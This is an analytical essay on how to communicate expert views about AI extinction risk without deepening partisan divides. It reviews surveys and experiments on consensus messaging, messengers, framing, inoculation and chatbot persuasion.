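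The average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. The reported median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by just one, from 40–60% to 60–80%.

The people surveyed had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll. People who find the idea of AI causing extinction absurd probably didn't attend, so the survey can't show how they would have reacted. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If the least convinced were the most likely to leave early, the results from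 the 89 who answered both would overstate how persuasive the event was.

The study had no control group either. In the climate replication, people who never saw the consensus message still became 0.18 points more worried about global warming by the end of the survey, almost two-thirds of the increase among those who did see it. At Harvard, some people may likewise have raised their estimates because they had spent an hour thinking about extinction, or because they knew what the speaker, one of the paper's two authors, wanted.

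Even with a control group, the event would not have tested a consensus message. Soares presented an argument, and the survey did not ask audience members which party they supported or what they thought most experts believed.

There is also reason to doubt that the last link in the chain, from concern to policy support, holds for AI. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who feared uncontrollable AI were more concerned about insufficient regulation. But this fear did not translate directly into support for legal rules, which depended largely on whether people thought the existing European rules were adequate. The study is correlational, so it can't show what would happen if a message made people more afraid. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) looked at public warnings by prominent figures since the release of ChatGPT and found little strong evidence that they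 had increased public interest in regulation. In September 2026, 91% of Americans told Quinnipiac that guardrails were important, so a message could hardly raise general support much further, though it might affect support for a particular law.

### When the experts are split

Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree moves nearly everyone in the same direction, because hardly anyone thinks the figure is higher. An honest message about the risk of extinction from AI would move people in different directions, because the typical researcher in the 2023 survey put the probability at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and many people's own estimates are higher.

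Suppose a message gives the median as 5%, and everyone who reads it moves a quarter of the way from their own estimate towards that figure. Someone who started at 1% goes up to 2%. Someone who started at 50%, like the average member of the Harvard audience, goes down to about 39%. The gap between them shrinks from 49 points to about 37, mostly because the more alarmed person became less so. That might disappoint a campaigner who wanted to increase concern, but an accurate message should move both people towards the median.

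A 5% chance of extinction is also hard to interpret. One reader may be relieved that experts expect humanity to survive, and another horrified that they think there is a one-in-twenty chance it won't. If these reactions differ by party, Democrats and Republicans could move in opposite directions on policy after seeing the same number, even if both remember it correctly.

A communicator could instead report the share of experts who agree with some claim, but the impression people get would depend largely on which claim was chosen. In the survey by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, only 3% of AI researchers mentioned existential risk when asked what worried them most. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that 78% of respondents said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If Ruth's favourite podcast quoted one figure and Walter's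 quoted the other, both listeners would learn an accurate fact but get a misleading idea of what experts think. With climate change, no equally accurate figure gives the opposite impression from the 97%.

The third possibility is to say plainly that experts disagree. In the Orchinik experiment, belief in human-caused climate change was lowest when people imagined an even split among scientists, which suggests that reporting a split would make people less sure of a claim. Reporting a split would also give everyone some real experts to agree with. In the earlier example, Ruth and Walter each heard from five experts on each side, and neither changed their mind about the danger.

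A split among experts can still be a good reason for caution when the possible harm is very large. If half the mushroom experts at a dinner thought a mushroom had a 10% chance of being deadly, most guests wouldn't eat it. Between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The comparison is imperfect because guests lose almost nothing by refusing a mushroom, whereas slowing AI could delay new medicines or let another country take the lead. People can therefore understand correctly that experts are split and still disagree about what to do.

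### The cost of overstating agreement

Near-unanimity seems to persuade people better than a modest majority, so campaigners may be tempted to claim more agreement than exists. Climate campaigners could defend the 97% figure when opponents called it a myth, because several surveys and reviews supported it. But a journalist who checked a claim that nearly all AI experts expect extinction would find it false.

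Suppose Walter thinks it 80% likely that a campaign group is careful with facts (odds of 4 to 1). He assumes that a careful group would exaggerate a figure like this 5% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time. If he finds out that the group has exaggerated, his new odds are

4 × (0.05 ÷ 0.50) = 0.4,

which means he now thinks it only 29% likely that the group is careful. Each accurate claim he checks after that multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.50, or 1.9, so the group would need four of them to get back above 80%. Few people check four claims from a group they have stopped trusting.

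The damage would probably be uneven. News outlets that already doubt the danger have more reason to report the exaggeration, so Walter is more likely to hear about it than Ruth. A false claim of consensus could then create a partisan gap in trust where there had been little or none. It could also hurt researchers who never made the claim, since Americans already consider AI scientists much less trustworthy than scientists in general.

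People who try to reassure the public by saying that experts dismiss the danger run the same risk, because a critic is likely to cite the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

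## Messengers and framings that narrow partisan gaps

Whether people believe a statement about AI experts may depend on who makes it and which policy it seems to support. Researchers have therefore tried changing a message's speaker or framing while keeping its facts the same. Several of these experiments brought opposing groups closer together, but most were about vaccines, energy or the climate. One changed how people felt about the other party but not their opinions on the issue.

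### Speakers who go against their own side

A warning is more informative if the speaker had a reason not to give it. Suppose Walter, a Republican, thinks a Democratic senator would call AI dangerous 80% of the time if it were dangerous and 60% of the time if it weren't. For a Republican senator, his figures are 40% and 10%. The Democrat's warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.33, so it raises Walter's estimate of the danger from 20% to 25%. The Republican's warning has a ratio of 4, so it raises his estimate from 20% to 50%. Walter would react this way even without party loyalty, though loyalty could add to the effect, since he won't lose friends by agreeing with a fellow Republican.

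In *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, Benegal and Scruggs (2018) had different partisan sources correct people's misperceptions of the scientific consensus. Republicans who spoke against their party's interest were the most likely to persuade people to acknowledge the consensus and agree with it. This result is about perceived consensus itself, but those Republicans were reporting a real consensus. AI experts don't agree about extinction, so a Republican who told voters that they do would be wrong.

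In an earlier experiment, reported in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) asked 1,538 American adults about vaccinating all girls against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Some participants read nothing further. Others read one argument for the programme and one against, from unnamed experts. The rest read the same two arguments with each author's photograph and a list of invented book titles that hinted at the author's values. One author had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood*, and another *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. The researchers matched authors to arguments at random, so either argument could come from a surprising author. They then measured how risky participants thought vaccination was on a scale from 1 to 4.

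| What participants read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments from unnamed experts | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Individualist author against the vaccine, egalitarian author for it | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Both authors equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| Egalitarian author against the vaccine, individualist author for it | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

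Swapping the authors cut the gap from 0.83 to 0.16, or by about four-fifths. The last three rows are estimates from a statistical model of all 1,032 people who saw an author, since only about 86 saw each of the 12 pairings. The model assumes that an author's values matter equally to everyone, so the table can't show which group is more open to a surprising speaker. Participants also answered straight after reading.

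The gap is the same in the first and last rows, but in the last row both groups rated the vaccine about half a point riskier. American health officials had recommended it for all girls aged 11 or 12. If they were right, swapping the authors left the two groups in near agreement but both further from the truth than people who had read nothing. The comparison is rough, because the researchers surveyed the people who had read nothing four months earlier. Still, the two conditions would look equally good if judged only by the gap.

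Kahan and colleagues advise campaigners against staging debates of this kind, because people who suspect that someone arranged the speakers will conclude that the argument must be weak. They point to Rick Perry, the conservative governor of Texas, who ordered HPV vaccination for schoolgirls in 2007. A Republican's support seemed as if it might calm the dispute. Then reporters revealed that the vaccine's manufacturer had contributed to Perry's re-election campaign, and the legislature overturned the order. Walter would react in much the same way if he learned that an AI safety group had paid his Republican senator. He would expect a paid senator to give the warning whether or not AI was dangerous, so the warning's likelihood ratio would fall to about 1.

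Kahan's team prefers to look for people of varied values who sincerely hold each position. This achieves less than swapping the two authors, since the gap was 0.50 when both were equally close to the reader's values. But an organiser can explain the method without spoiling it, which is a reasonable test of whether a technique is manipulative. It would also stop broadcasters from accidentally increasing polarisation. Kahan's *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* reports that people became more polarised when news reports or the advocates' appearance suggested a conflict between groups. A television debate about AI between a Democrat who is worried and a Republican who isn't would also suggest such a conflict.

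### Remedies that suit the audience

Some people may resist evidence of a danger because they dislike the usual remedy. If so, they should judge the evidence more fairly when it comes with a remedy they like. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tested this on about 3,000 people in the United States and England in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*. Geoengineering is the use of large-scale technology to counter global warming, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

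Each participant first read one of three news stories. In one, scientists called for stricter limits on carbon dioxide emissions, and in another they called for investment in geoengineering. The third was about who should pay for traffic lights. Everyone then read the same article, which the researchers had put together from genuine papers. It reported that carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought, so planned limits on emissions would not prevent disasters.

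Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians disagreed less about the quality of the research if they had read the geoengineering story than if they had read the story about limits. But they disagreed about as much as members of the two groups who had read about traffic lights. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an unwelcome remedy can widen a gap than that a welcome one can narrow it. Kahan's team replies that in real life people always hear about climate change together with what to do about it, so comparing the two climate stories is fairer.

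The gap narrowed because both groups shifted. Compared with people who read about limits, hierarchical individualists who read about geoengineering rated the research about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, and egalitarian communitarians rated it about a fifth lower. The gap in beliefs about the risks of climate change did not vary significantly between the stories. If the research was sound, half of the narrowing came from egalitarian communitarians becoming less willing to believe something true.

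Kahan and colleagues argue that the aim should be to remove whatever stops people from considering evidence with an open mind, and that success should not be measured by whether people move towards a particular conclusion. That standard suits the organiser of a public debate, but it is a poor one for someone who wants people to know what experts think, since two groups can agree on a wrong answer.

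Moral reframing is a related method, in which a speaker argues for a policy using the audience's values. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication* (2026), Scheufele, who has studied framing for almost three decades, recommends building messages around the audience's values rather than the speaker's. He notes that American conservatives increasingly talk about "energy independence" and "global competitiveness" instead of climate change. This could well close a gap in support for a policy, but a conservative who backs solar power to avoid importing oil has learned nothing about what climate scientists think. Similarly, a Republican might support security tests for AI models to protect them from Chinese spies and still think that hardly any experts worry about extinction.

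### Framing AI itself

Framing can strongly affect what people think of AI. In May 2024, researchers gave about 3,000 Americans either a short definition of AI or the definition followed by a mock news article of about 400 words. One version described AI's benefits for health, work, safety and education, and the other described risks in the same areas. On a seven-point scale, the article on benefits raised people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points, and the article on risks lowered them by 0.80.

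The article on risks also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points. It made people slightly more likely to say that science replaces old problems with new ones, a drawback that anyone who warns about AI should consider. The article on benefits did not reduce support for regulation.

These effects are averages across everyone, so they show that framing moves opinion but not that it narrows the partisan gap. The gap stays the same if an article moves Democrats and Republicans equally. The articles also dealt with harms such as surveillance and job losses, which people find easier to imagine than extinction.

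*AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, reports that participants found catastrophic AI risks plausible only after hearing a real example of harm. After hearing about present problems and future risks, conservatives were "grudgingly willing to accept government regulation". In the second round of testing, the script added a story about Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Participants responded by mentioning films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Because both changes were made in the same round, the test can't separate their effects.

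### Warning people before the doubts arrive

Someone can make people doubt that scientists agree without saying anything false, by stressing the uncertainty that all science involves. Bolsen and Druckman (2015) call this politicisation, and in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* they tested ways to protect people from it. Their 2,484 participants read about either fracking or carbon nanotubes, tiny tubes that can turn sunlight into electricity. The table gives the share of each group who supported the technology.

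| What participants read | Fracking | Carbon nanotubes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 22% |
| Favourable scientific findings | 95% | 94% |
| The findings, with a politicising passage | 4% | 17% |
| A warning, then the findings with the passage | 95% | 95% |
| The findings with the passage, then a correction | 20% | 32% |
| The same, after a request to be even-handed | 85% | 76% |

The politicising passage said that advocates select their evidence and that this makes it unclear what to believe. The warning and the correction, worded almost identically, both told people to ignore such claims because most scientists favoured the technology. The warning preserved the whole effect of the scientific findings, while the correction recovered only part of it.

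Bolsen and Druckman acknowledge that the percentages exaggerate the effects. People who know nothing about a technology tend to choose the middle of the scale, so a modest shift can make nearly all of them count as supporters. Even so, average support for fracking was about 3.5 points higher on a seven-point scale with the warning, which is a huge difference. Effects on a familiar subject would probably be much smaller.

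Bolsen and Druckman attribute the advantage of warnings to motivated reasoning. People judge new information by the opinion they already have, which favors whoever speaks first. That should make us uneasy about the method, since it would work just as well for someone who is wrong. With his "hoax" posts, President Trump could be giving supporters a warning of this kind, telling them to dismiss alarmed AI experts they have not yet heard.

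The wording is also a problem. The warning cited "a consensus of scientists" that the technology was better for the environment than other ways of producing energy, and the researchers rightly told participants afterward that this was debatable. A public campaign can't debrief its audience, so an honest warning about AI would have to read something like "People will tell you that all the experts are terrified, or that none of them are, and surveys support neither claim." It might well be less effective, because it gives people no clear conclusion to defend.

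Asking people to be even-handed is easier to justify. The correction worked far better in the last group, whose participants learned at the start that they would have to give reasons for their opinion. A teacher or the chair of a citizens' panel can ask for reasons in this way, which isn't possible in a television advertisement.

### Feeling warmer towards the other party

Other researchers try to reduce dislike of the other party's supporters (affective polarization) rather than disagreement about an issue. One way is to challenge people's expectations of how the other side thinks. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue, wrote down their position, and discussed it with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak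 as a Democrat or a Republican, and to agree or disagree with the participant.

Compared with people whose chatbot came from their own party and agreed with them, people who talked to an agreeing chatbot from the other party showed 11% less affective polarization, mostly because they felt warmer towards that party. Affective polarization was 7% lower among people whose own party's chatbot disagreed with them, mostly because they felt colder towards their own party, which not everyone would consider an improvement.

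Participants also came to think the parties were closer together on the issue they had discussed. The perceived distance fell by 19% after talking with an opponent who agreed with them and by 9% after talking with an ally who disagreed. But participants' own positions did not change detectably, and when 1,627 of them answered again at least four weeks later, the effects on feelings had disappeared. Everyone in the experiment had a conversation, so it can't show whether any of these conversations was better than none.

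If the same thing happened with AI, Ruth might like Republicans more and Walter might like Democrats more without either changing their mind about the danger of extinction. That could still help indirectly, because people who dislike the other party less may be more willing to listen to an expert they associate with it. The experiment did not test this, and any benefit would have to come before the warmer feelings faded.

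It is also unclear whether participants came to see the other party more accurately. Ruth learns almost nothing about real Republicans from a made-up one who agrees with her about tariffs. If she had exaggerated the disagreement, her new estimate may be closer to the truth, but on an issue where the parties really are far apart, it may be further away. A campaign that used such chatbots without saying that their politics were invented would also deceive people.

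Real polling figures avoid both problems. Ruth could learn, for example, that most Republican voters in a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted compulsory security testing. This would correct her mistake if she had assumed that Republicans oppose all regulation, but she wouldn't learn anything about experts from it.

### Statements from a pope, a senator and an investor

The Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank concerned with marriage and family, has tested what voters think of well-known people's statements about AI. It surveyed almost 6,200 voters in December 2025 for *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026).

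| Source | What the statement says | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Developers should make "moral discernment" central to what they do, and their systems should show "a genuine reverence for life" | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI "is working against the working man, his liberty and his worth" | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Gains to quality of life from faster scientific progress "will be enormous" | 38% |
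| David Sacks, then White House AI adviser | America must "do everything we can to help our companies win" | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be the "best" thing "our civilization has ever created" | 32% |

The institute removed the speakers' names before showing people the statements, so the results concern the messages alone and can't show whether anyone trusts the pope or distrusts Andreessen. Some of the institute's publicity obscures this. The Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026), which covers the survey's Utah voters, describes Leo as "by far the most popular spokesman", although those voters did not know they were reading the pope's words.

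The institute also takes a side in this debate. It has campaigned against federal preemption, which would stop states from regulating AI, and its *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* calls rapid, lightly regulated development "a political loser for Republicans". Toscano and Stone say they worded their questions neutrally, and some respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. But the quotations were unevenly chosen, which neutral questions can't correct. Hardly anyone would object to moral discernment, while Andreessen's full statement goes on to call developing AI a moral obligation. Quotations from a milder enthusiast and a harsher critic might have reversed the ranking.

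The agreement figures are for voters as a whole, so the test can't show whether any of these messages narrows a partisan gap. It also can't show whether they affect perceived consensus, because none of the statements is about what experts think. To separate the messenger's effect from the message's, researchers could show each statement to some people with the speaker's name, to others with a different name, and to the rest with no name, then compare Democrats' and Republicans' responses.

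Adding the pope's name to a statement might not narrow partisan gaps. PRRI's *One Year In, Pope Leo XIV Reveals Political Divides Among U.S. Catholics* found that 70% of Catholics with a favourable view of Leo preferred a religiously diverse country, compared with 53% of those with an unfavourable view. So Catholics' opinions of him are already linked to other political attitudes. In 2026 he published *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter to the world's Catholics on technology. The letter's recommendations for AI directly contrast with the Trump administration's approach, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *How Pope Leo's Call to Disarm AI Clashes With Trump's Tech-First Agenda* (2026). Some Republicans may now see his name as a sign of which political side a statement is on.

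In the survey's one experiment, each respondent considered a congressional candidate whose party and position on AI the researchers had chosen at random. Candidates who wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children gained support among both Trump and Harris voters. In a separate question, 70% of voters wanted companies to be liable if a chatbot talked a depressed teenager into suicide, and 69% if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Voters can evidently take loss of control seriously when the example is concrete, although they may support liability for a disaster without expecting one.

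### A coalition of left and right

The signatories of the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence include people who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. A conservative who sees only Rice's name may take the statement for a Democratic cause, and a liberal may likewise think it populist after seeing only Bannon's. Seeing both names makes it hard to tell which party the statement belongs to.

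The HPV experiment suggests that a coalition should help somewhat. The gap was smaller, but did not disappear, when readers did not associate one argument with their own side and the other with their opponents. A coalition also avoids the charge of manipulation if its members sincerely agree and can explain why.

But it can still mislead people about what experts think. Bannon and Rice know about politics, and their signatures are evidence of concern across party lines but not of what AI researchers think. Someone who sees hundreds of famous names beside those of Hinton and Bengio could easily conclude that most experts support a ban.

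It is unclear how the statement affected public opinion. The Future of Life Institute, which published it, had polled American adults shortly beforehand, finishing on 5 October. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and this was the most popular approach among both Democrats and Republicans. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that the technology was safe. The coalition may therefore have reflected existing agreement. Researchers could test whether it also created agreement by randomly showing people the statement with signatories from both parties, signatories from one party, or no signatories, and asking what they think most experts believe.

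### Chatbots as messengers

More and more people could learn what experts think by asking a chatbot. Chatbots can be persuasive on subjects where experts agree, but their influence depends partly on whether people see them as politically neutral.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the economists' view. Among those who received no warning about bias, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The chatbot persuaded both Democrats and Republicans.

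Others first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favoured the opposing party. In the strongest version, they also saw a photograph of Sam Altman with Trump or with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House, depending on which party they opposed. Their agreement with the mistaken belief fell by only 0.86 points, 28% less than without the warning, and 22% abandoned the belief completely, compared with 34% of those who weren't warned. People who saw the warning stayed engaged, writing and arguing more, as one would expect of people defending their side.

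An accusation of bias made the chatbot less persuasive, but almost three-quarters of its effect remained. Although the reduction did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, in practice the two parties may not hear the accusation equally often. Trump has frequently called AI "woke", and Republicans who saw no warning were already more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. If only one party's supporters heard the accusation, the same accurate conversation could leave people who had started with the same belief about a third of a point apart.

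AI risk would be a harder test than economics. AI researchers are divided, so the chatbot would have no single expert view to persuade people of, and it would be describing the dangers of its own maker's products. Walter and Ruth could each suspect it of playing down the risk to protect sales or exaggerating it to make the technology sound powerful. Developers could reduce this suspicion by having the chatbot give the survey questions, the range of answers and the number of researchers who responded, so that people could check its account without having to trust the company.
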